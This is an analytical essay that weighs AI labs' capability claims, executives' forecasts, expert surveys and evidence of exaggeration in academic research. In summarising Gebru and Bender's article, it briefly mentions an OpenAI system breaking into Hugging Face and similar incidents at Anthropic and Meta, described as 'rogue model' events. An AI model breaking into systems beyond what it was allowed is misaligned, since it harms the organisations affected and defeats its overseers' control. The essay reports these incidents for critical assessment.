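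These are serious complaints from people whose careers are at stake, but they would have no need to ask OpenAI to stop if they believed its models could not do mathematics. Critics who want to reject the results, and have the skill to find a mistake in them, also have a strong reason to publish it. The shortage of reported mistakes is therefore fairly good evidence for OpenAI's claims, and better evidence than praise from its supporters would be.

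OpenAI has sometimes withheld details that other researchers want. By November 2026 it had a computer-checked proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the prize problems, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. In *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, Linford (2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked Lean version, but that the company had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof. A November 2026 Yam News report on the prize problems listed the other half, on the mass gap, as still open.

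OpenAI, which has a stake in the result, chose those physicists, but the computer would have rejected a faulty step whoever they were. Without the missing pages, other researchers can still be confident that the result is true, but they may learn very little about why.

### The case that it was hype

Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, MIT Technology Review published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* by Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Both have spent years criticizing the claims made for language models, so they would lose some standing if there were a real breakthrough.

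Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of the article, review the year's events: the Mythos announcement, the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the mathematical results. They ask whether these were civilization-changing breakthroughs or just marketing. According to the introduction to that edition, experts who looked closely found that the break-ins were security failures and that the mathematics was less novel than it seemed. According to the introduction to the Turkish translation, bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), they also complain that terms like "rogue model" make products sound superhuman and help companies avoid responsibility for what they have done.

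They make a good point about responsibility, and it applies no matter how capable the agents were. López de Mántaras made the same point about the companies' warnings.

Their point about security is weaker evidence against capability, because a system that breaks into a poorly secured company has still broken in, and many companies are poorly secured.

Critics were right that the Navier–Stokes proof owed a great deal to earlier human work. But later results count against their explanation that it was mostly marketing, and do not support their claims about what the models could do. Within two months, OpenAI had released results on hundreds of other problems, many with computer-checked proofs, and had made progress on another prize problem.

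The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics, argues more carefully, warning about the commercial motives behind companies' work in the field. OpenAI's behavior in September fits that warning well. Aaronson estimates that the company spent at least $15 million on computing to solve a problem whose $1 million prize it doesn't intend to collect. Altman said OpenAI had been curious whether its model could match what the company had heard about Anthropic's. According to Mills, OpenAI presents the result as evidence of how fast its systems are improving.

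The theorem is true, although the motive was commercial. A breakthrough may also be a company's best marketing, a possibility that Gebru and Bender omit when they ask whether it was a breakthrough or marketing. A commercial motive does help explain which problems a lab works on, how loudly it announces the answers and how much credit it gives to other people, so the declaration's warning is useful for judging those choices.

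Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who once worked at OpenAI for two years, reacted in the opposite way. He plainly admitted that he had been wrong about AI and wrote that the Singularity, a runaway transformation of the world by machine intelligence, "*has already started*". This claim goes further than anything OpenAI had said about the proof, and it is hard to reconcile with the Epoch tests, in which the best models could not reliably make a decent chart in the house style. Aaronson did say that the Singularity was "wildly unevenly distributed", which makes his claim easier to defend but also harder to test.

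### Why these cases can't give a rate

| Claim | Who checked it | Their stake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos surpasses all but the most skilled humans at hacking | AI Security Institute | Needs access to labs' models | Partly upheld |
| Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws | Reviewers of a sample, then journalists | Journalists want readers | Partly upheld |
| Llama 4 Maverick is second on LMArena | LMArena | Wants companies to use it and users to trust it | Not upheld |
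| o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | Epoch AI | OpenAI paid for the benchmark | Partly upheld |
| GPT-6 Astra leads in software engineering and professional work | Epoch AI | Graders were judging their own jobs | Partly upheld |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Thomas Bloom | Runs the list of problems | Not upheld |
| An OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem | Lean, then mathematicians | Mathematicians compete with AI | Upheld |
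| 722 manuscripts solve or advance 372 problems | Lean for 45%, mathematicians for the rest | The same | Upheld, apart from three |
| An OpenAI model proved a result on Yang–Mills theory | Lean and physicists | OpenAI chose the physicists | Upheld |

These tests don't give a meaningful failure rate for frontier labs' claims, because nobody has settled what counts as one claim. Two of these nine claims were not upheld, which is 22%. But if we count each of the 722 manuscripts as a claim, which is also reasonable, there are five failures among 730 claims, or less than 1%.

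These cases may also make exaggeration look more common than it is, because journalists are more likely to write about a claim that was overstated than one that was accurate. Suppose the labs make 1,000 checkable claims in a year and overstate 100 of them. If journalists write about half of the overstated claims and 5% of the 900 accurate ones, readers will hear of 50 overstated claims and 45 accurate ones. They may think that the labs exaggerate more than half the time, when the true figure is one in ten.

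The table can also understate how much companies exaggerate. Companies decide which models to let outsiders test and which proofs to publish, and they are likely to choose the ones that will do well. The table can't include claims about systems that no outsider has seen or forecasts of what AI will do in five years, and executives may inflate those claims most.

To measure how often the labs' claims fail, a researcher could list every capability claim in their announcements over a year, write down in advance what would count as a failure, and test a random sample. The hardest part would be getting access to the systems the claims describe. For example, the Llama 4 that Meta released and the o3 that OpenAI sold were different from the models in the announcements.

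## Forecasts and surveys of company and university experts

Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so the only way to check a forecast is to wait. Some executives and professors have put dates on their forecasts for about ten years, and many of those dates have passed. Scoring a forecast fairly requires knowing what would have counted as success when it was made, and forecasters often leave that vague.

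### Amodei on who writes the code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he describes a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and says "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He adds that in twelve months AI may be writing "essentially all of the code". The deadlines for these forecasts were September 2025 and March 2026.

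Most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code written by programmers everywhere. By that standard the first forecast failed. Few companies were better placed to use AI than Google, and in October 2025 its parent company told investors that AI generated nearly half of Google's code. That same month, Amodei said his forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so he was right about the direction, but his forecast was too early for programmers elsewhere.

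Amodei can still defend his forecast because he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. If an AI agent writes 900 lines, an engineer writes 100, and the engineer then deletes 800 of the agent's lines, AI wrote 90% of the original 1,000 lines but only half of the 200 that remain.

Amodei went on to say that programmers would still have to decide on the overall design and judge whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive as long as it couldn't do those parts. People who quote the forecast often leave this out, though it shows he was not predicting that 90% of programmers would be out of work by September.

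In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a good record for a ten-year forecast, but a year or two is much longer than the three to six months he had allowed in his forecast about code.

### Altman on agents and new ideas

In a January 2025 essay, "Reflections", Sam Altman wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". Agents did join the workforce in programming, where many engineers began handing them whole tasks that year. It is doubtful that they materially changed companies' output. In a McKinsey survey from the middle of 2025, 23% of respondents said their organization was expanding its use of agents, and only 39% said AI of any kind had affected its profits. Altman's forecast is hard to prove wrong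 because he wrote "may" and "first", so a few agents at a few companies would be enough to fulfill it.

His next forecast was more accurate. In June 2025 he wrote, "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights." The OpenAI model that settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 meets any reasonable standard for this, even allowing for how much it relied on earlier mathematicians' work, though the forecast was vague enough that almost any small discovery might have counted.

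One of Altman's forecasts is still open. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that runs surveys and tournaments of forecasters, quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AGI "will probably get developed" during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Whether the forecast comes true depends on the definition of AGI. Jensen Huang already calls GPT-6 Astra AGI. The institute's much stricter definition, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

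The heads of the labs also disagree with one another. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That August, Demis Hassabis expected something we could reasonably call AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years", or 2030 to 2035. The difference fits Stein's model, since Anthropic, unlike Google, has had to keep raising money, but it could also be an ordinary disagreement between two scientists.

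### Musk on self-driving cars

Elon Musk has the clearest record of missed dates. His company Tesla has sold an upgrade called Full Self-Driving for thousands of dollars, so he has had a direct reason to tell customers that their cars would soon drive themselves.

| When he spoke | What he forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
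| April 2019 | "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | End of 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxis |
| July 2020 | "the basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | End of 2020 | Drivers still had to supervise the car |
| January 2022 | "I would be shocked if we do not achieve full self-driving" safer than a human this year | End of 2022 | Drivers still had to supervise the car |
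| July 2025 | Autonomous rides for about "half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Small services in Austin and around San Francisco, with Tesla employees in the cars |

"Level five" means a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Musk could argue that "basic functionality" is less than a finished product, but his other forecasts are hard to excuse. He has mostly responded to missed deadlines by announcing new ones. Investors still kept backing his companies, which suggests that the penalty for a failed forecast can be very small for a speaker with other successes.

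Waymo, Google's sister company, was less late than Tesla with self-driving cars. It began offering driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By the end of 2024, autonomous cars provided 0.27% of US rideshare trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Musk's forecasts about AI have been equally bold but harder to judge. In December 2024 he called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. AI did not do so on any ordinary reading, but that doesn't prove him wrong, because he said only that it was becoming more likely.

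### Professors with dates of their own

Geoffrey Hinton made one of the most famous failed forecasts by an academic. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten.

American hospitals still had more openings for radiologists than they could fill in 2025, and training programs offered a record 1,208 places. Software had become good at some narrow tasks, such as spotting a particular abnormality in one kind of scan, but radiologists also choose tests, combine findings and talk to other doctors. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing. The forecast was partly right if it covered only image analysis, but patients would have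 waited longer for scans if medical schools had followed his advice to stop training radiologists.

Hinton was a professor at the University of Toronto and also worked part-time for Google, so his mistake was both an academic's and a company expert's. He was a pioneer of deep learning, and scientific pride may have misled him as easily as his Google salary.

Other academics have expected too little. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then at both Meta and New York University, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Even a "GPT-5000" would fail, he said. Within about a year, ChatGPT could explain it. (LeCun could still say that a model can give the right answer without understanding it, though that is a harder claim to test.)

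Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a forecast that was much easier to score because it named a test and a date. ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his midterm exams, and in January 2023 he bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his midterms by January 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam, and Caplan admitted that he would probably lose.

Academic researchers also have historical reasons for caution. The AAAI (2025) report on the future of AI research, published by the field's main scientific society, says in its chapter on ethics and safety that AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much. Other computer scientists looked down on the field, and AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. The same chapter says that five years earlier, most AI researchers "would have laughed" at the idea of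 guiding a system's behavior with instructions in plain English, which companies now do routinely. Researchers who learned caution from past exaggerations could easily underestimate newer systems.

### What large groups of forecasters expected

Famous individuals are a poor sample, so tournaments with many forecasters are more informative. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on four benchmarks through the prediction platform Hypermind, with $30,000 in prizes. The best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt thought the second figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

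The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They expected the best model to score 57%, but it scored 67.5%. However, they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately altered pictures.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Four of those concerned AI's results on tests. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

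| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four of these results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the experts would have given the whole set a probability about 65 times higher than the superforecasters did. Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters.

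Participants expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and at least thirty times more carbon to be captured from the air than was. A general reluctance to predict progress is therefore unlikely to explain why they underestimated AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended current trends. Amodei describes a similar method. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had measured how models improved when training cost $1,000 or $10,000, and predicted that the trend would continue when it cost billions. The tournament gives that method some support, although the algorithm did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

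Executives who predicted fast progress have been more accurate than most independent forecasters on test scores and mathematics. Musk's predictions about driverless cars were years too early, and Amodei's predictions about programming were too early for companies other than his own. A plausible reason is that a lab controls how quickly its model improves on a benchmark, but not how quickly hospitals, regulators and other companies change what they do.

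### The finding that 76% doubt scaling

The AAAI also surveyed AI researchers for its 2025 report, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield cited the result as evidence that most academics side with LeCun, who had said that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI.

LeCun was working for Meta when he said this, so he is an awkward example of an academic disagreeing with industry. The survey also included people from industry. Of its 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

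The 76% is also based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with bodies. If the share for AGI was in the same range, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have picked the topic because they had strong opinions about it.

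More importantly, the question was about a method rather than a date. Someone could doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect AGI by 2030 because researchers will invent something better. Companies are looking for new methods as well as building bigger models, so an executive could agree with the 76% and still make Altman's forecast. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the question, since the models that produced them may have depended on training methods that were not yet "current" when people answered.

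Many respondents also had a professional stake in other approaches. Nearly 62% of those who answered the relevant question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit logical rules. Much of the field worked on such methods before language models displaced them. These researchers may know exactly what language models lack, but they also have a reason to hope that the models fall short.

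### Asking both groups the same questions

When company and university researchers answer the same survey questions, their answers differ much less than the public debate suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

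Researchers in industry gave a median probability of 12.75% to such machines having an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among those in academia. Both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they checked made no significant difference to when respondents expected such machines. However, people who had been undergraduates in Asia expected them 11 years earlier than everyone else.

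The wording of the question mattered even more. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and their answers averaged 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied 34 years. A separate question asked when machines could do every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for tasks, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found similar effects of wording and region among 296 researchers in 2019. A single year from such a survey is therefore an unreliable standard for judging whether an executive is exaggerating.

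These surveys may also miss some of the most optimistic people. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the share of industry people among respondents was only 61% of their share among non-respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, raises the opposite worry, that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to take part. "Industry" also includes a bank's data scientists as well as the staff of frontier labs.

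*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a roughly monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute with new questions each time, compares the groups more directly. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups and found statistically significant differences in only 32. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold it used, so some of the differences may be real, but the industry group was not consistently more optimistic.

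Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which limits what the comparison can show about frontier labs. If individual forecasts of AGI's arrival have a standard deviation of 15 years, a comparison of those 20 people with the 76 computer scientists would miss a true gap of seven years about half the time.

The panel did differ sharply from the heads of the labs. Asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid-progress scenario in 2030, members answered 23% on average, which isn't quite the same as giving it a 23% probability. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while Amodei had said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years.

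The main divide may therefore be between chief executives and everyone else, including others in their industry. That fits the suspicion that incentives lead to overstatement fairly well, since founders have the most to gain. But journalists quote the boldest executives more than the cautious ones, and the institute compared selected quotations from executives with a whole panel's median answers.

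On some questions, later events have been closer to the executives' predictions. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI did so in September 2026. In the eighth round, held in April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated this figure at 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

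The same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% success was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length at 80% success grew equally fast, it would rise from three hours to eight in about five months.

Panel experts who took part in both the first and eighth rounds slightly raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute's summary of the eighth round does not report industry and academic experts separately.

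The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the panel's ninth round, reports that experts and superforecasters also thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. When the panel began, about 94% of its experts worked outside the five leading companies, so this concern can't simply be marketing for those companies' products. Some of the policy specialists do study AI's dangers for a living, which gives them an interest of their own.

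### Why a gap would not prove bias

Even if company researchers did expect faster progress than academics, money might not be the reason. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests that people who already expect fast progress are more likely to join the labs, so their views could differ from academics' views before they are hired.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of when several groups expected a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 among people at a conference on AGI and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. The survey did not compare companies with universities. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) suggests that people who choose to work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it soon.

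Executives look more honest if self-selection explains their forecasts, but the forecasts are no more accurate. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and researchers' honest guesses scatter around that year with a standard deviation of ten years. Everyone who guesses a date before 2035 joins a lab, and the others stay at universities. The lab researchers' average guess will be about 2029, eleven years too early, and the academics' will be about 2045, five years too late. Both groups are wrong even though nobody has lied or responded to an incentive, and each group hears mostly from colleagues who agree.

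Insiders may also know more because they see models before release. This early access should help most with forecasts for the next few months and hardly at all with forecasts for 2040. It can also mislead them. If Amodei could see AI taking over the programming at Anthropic in March 2025, he had good evidence about Anthropic, but he seems to have assumed that the rest of the world would follow almost immediately.

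Selective memory also distorts the comparison. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within a few years AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer. Someone who makes 100 forecasts with 75% confidence, and judges the odds perfectly, will still get about 25 wrong, and a critic could cite only those. People remember Hinton's advice to radiologists partly because it was vivid, but hardly anybody keeps a list of professors who said in 2019 that computers would not write good essays in their lifetimes.

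A better test of bias is whether people's forecasts change when their employer does. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and said he no longer thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away. His forecast had become more dramatic as he gave up a salary that might have encouraged exaggeration. LeCun was skeptical of language models while Meta was spending billions on them, and remained so after he left. He now has a financial interest in that skepticism, because his new company is developing an alternative.

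## Studies of exaggeration in academic research

Forecasts are a small part of what professors publish. Most of their claims appear in papers, press releases and grant applications, and other researchers can check those claims against the evidence behind them. Many of the best studies that do this come from medicine, where an exaggerated finding can hurt patients, but some examine AI.

### Press releases and abstracts

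Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, tested whether journalists are to blame for exaggerated science news, as scientists tend to assume. They took 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and compared them with the papers they described and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying results from animals or cells to people.

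| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News that contained it when the release did | News that contained it when the release did not | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Other releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behavior | 40% of 213 | 58% | 17% | 59% | 52% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% of 182 | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Human relevance claimed from nonhuman research | 36% of 105 | 86% | 10% | 50% | 43% |

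Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases. Scientists usually draft these with press officers and approve them, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible. The percentages cover only cases where the question applied. For example, the 85 releases with exaggerated advice were 40% of those involving advice, but 18% of all 462.

The exaggeration may not have won much extra coverage. Exaggerated press releases were about seven percentage points more likely to be covered, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and nobody knows how the same releases would have done without the exaggeration. But people respond to the rewards they expect, so a mistaken belief that reporters want hype would be enough to make them exaggerate.

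Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration only relative to the scientific paper. A press release that faithfully repeated an inflated paper therefore counted as accurate, while a fair summary of an overly cautious paper could count as exaggerated. They think the first problem is more common.

Universities can apparently improve. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report fewer false claims of cause after the first study appeared. (Fittingly, their title says "following", which stops short of claiming that the study caused the change.)

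Scientists also promote their work in the papers themselves. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, searched the titles and abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for 25 positive words such as "novel", "unprecedented" and "amazing". The share containing at least one rose from 2.0% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014. They calculated that if the trend continued, every abstract would contain the word "novel" by 2123.

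*Positivity?*, an article on the linguistics blog Language Log, found a flaw in the calculation. Only 40% of the database's 1975 entries had an abstract, compared with 86% in 2014, and abstracts had also become longer, which made them more likely to contain any given word. Measured per million words, the positive words became about four times as common, not nine. Some weren't positive in context, as in "bright sunlight" or "supportive care". The word "we", which isn't a sign of exaggeration, rose even faster.

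Grant applicants have a more obvious motive to exaggerate. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* covers 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The share with at least one promotional adjective rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. The frequency of these adjectives rose by about 7,000 per million words, or roughly three more per average-length abstract. Because the sample leaves out failed applications, it can't show whether the adjectives helped anyone win a grant.

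Counting words doesn't show whether a claim is false, since some of the methods called novel were novel. But *Expressive Punctuation and Subjective Adjectives in Biomedical Abstracts for Scholarly Communication* (2026) cites studies in which an abstract's wording influenced how people interpreted the findings.

### AI that matched doctors

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told hospitals to stop training radiologists, and within three years dozens of papers seemed to support him. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomized studies comparing deep learning with expert doctors at reading medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, researchers wrote that the AI did at least as well as the doctors.

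Only nine of the 81 studies tested AI on new cases as they arose instead of on old images, and only six did so in a working clinic. Half the studies compared AI with four or fewer experts. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 studies to be at high risk of bias, for example because they included too few patients or didn't allow for overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't occur elsewhere. In seven papers, researchers said their algorithm was ready for use on patients, but only two of those teams had tested it in a working clinic.

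A result with a high risk of bias can still be right. Two randomized trials had been completed by then, with different results. In the first, an AI system for diagnosing cataracts in children was 87% accurate, compared with 99% for senior consultants. The system had scored 98% in an earlier nonrandomized test. In the second, doctors who had AI assistance during colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% for doctors without it.

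Corporate funding can't explain most of the strong claims. Of the 81 studies, nine had commercial funding, one had mixed funding and 12 did not report their funding. Even if all 22 of these said that AI matched doctors, so did at least 39 of the other 59 (66%), which had academic funding or none. The researchers may still have had personal ties to companies, as many professors do.

The claims were also hard to check, even though they were published in journals. Only six teams released their code, four released their data, and one released both. Rivals therefore had little chance of finding mistakes, though their checking is supposed to be the safeguard when teams race to publish first.

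*Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, a narrower review published in 2025, covers 27 studies of AI that looks for swelling of the optic nerve, which can be a sign of dangerous pressure in the skull. Most of the studies still did not meet the reporting standards for AI in medical imaging. Their results sections were the worst, often lacking basic information about the patients.

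### Leakage

Researchers can also inflate a result by accident. In machine learning, one way is leakage, which means that a model's test score depends on information or patterns that would be absent in real use. Suppose 30% of the patients in a test also appeared in the training data. A program that memorized those patients and flipped a coin for the rest would score 65% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), even though it would diagnose new patients no better than chance. Leakage can also be subtler, as when one team predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.

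*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathered 22 papers in which researchers had documented leakage in their own fields, covering 294 affected studies in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 studies in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because people are more likely to audit a field they already distrust. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers on law, and another in 18 of 122 on brain imaging.

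Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers with complete data and code, four of which claimed that complex machine learning did much better than logistic regression, a statistical method that is decades old. They found errors only in those four, all of which were from leading journals. If errors had been equally likely to occur in any four of the 12 papers, the chance of finding them in exactly those four would have been 1 in 495.

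After the errors were corrected, the complex models did no better than the old method in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Researchers can exaggerate their results without being dishonest. The inventor of a new method is more likely to look for errors when it performs badly than when it performs well, so errors that favor the method are more likely to be published. Journals also prefer impressive results. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation produced the same pattern with scientists who never cheated. However, a dozen papers on one subject can't show how common the pattern is.

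Kapoor and Narayanan built their reputations partly on criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, so they had something to gain from these findings. They published their data and code, and Narayanan admits making several such mistakes in his own work.

Leakage can occur even in papers published in prestigious journals. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that other researchers had cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage in 2023. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

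Most of these scientists were using machine learning to study other subjects, such as disease or war. Some academics face weaker checks than companies do in one respect. An engineer who sells a leaky model will probably hear from customers that it doesn't work, but a political scientist whose model is never used after publication may not find out.

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without these, readers can't tell whether one model's small lead over another is due to chance.

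An outside examiner helps expose exaggerated claims. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* describes how the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, to support its marketing. In 2015 the academics who ran the test noticed that Baidu had submitted answers far more often than the rules allowed, and they announced this within weeks of Baidu's claim. They could detect the extra submissions because they kept the correct answers and graded every entry themselves.

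### What company money changes

In medicine, researchers have measured how much results depend on who funds the research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials name their funders, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. It was written for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence.

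Studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that it worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion. If half of the other studies found that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would have. Six of the papers also checked whether researchers' conclusions agreed with their results. The two agreed only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others, which is close to a direct measure of overstatement.

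*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports no difference between industry-sponsored trials and others on four standard checks for bias, including whether researchers lost track of patients or reported their results selectively. But a sponsor can influence a trial before it begins, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak rival. It may also pay for large trials only when a drug has done well in small ones, in which case part of the difference in results is genuine. Lundh and colleagues conclude that industry sponsorship causes a bias that the standard checks miss. They are probably right, but the ratio of 1.27 doesn't measure how much of the difference is due to bias.

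These figures compare funding sources, not companies with professors. University doctors run many of the sponsored trials, so the same professor can appear on both sides of the comparison.

Nobody appears to have done an equivalent review for AI, combining a large number of studies and comparing their results by funder. It would be difficult, partly because AI papers don't always name a funder and rarely measure a common outcome, as medical trials can with patients' survival. Company researchers also tend to test their own company's models. If Google's researchers report better results than a university team, the reason could be bias, a better model or more computing power. A fair test would give the same model and tasks to several teams with different funding, and would itself need a funder with no stake in the result.

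### Questions that go unstudied

Researchers can also mislead people without overstating any result, by avoiding questions that might have unwelcome answers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit proportionally among those institutions.

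Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and to known problems, such as misinformation. They found these topics in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The gap is small, and the companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general (16%) than the universities did (12%).

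The groups differed more in which problems they chose. The companies published almost as many papers as the universities on the accuracy of AI systems (24 and 28), although they published less than half as many overall. They published 8 papers on misinformation, while the universities published 53. This difference may arise because companies lose customers when their chatbots make mistakes, whereas misinformation often harms people who never bought the product. Neither group published much on how AI influences people's behavior, and none of the 22 papers on that subject dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

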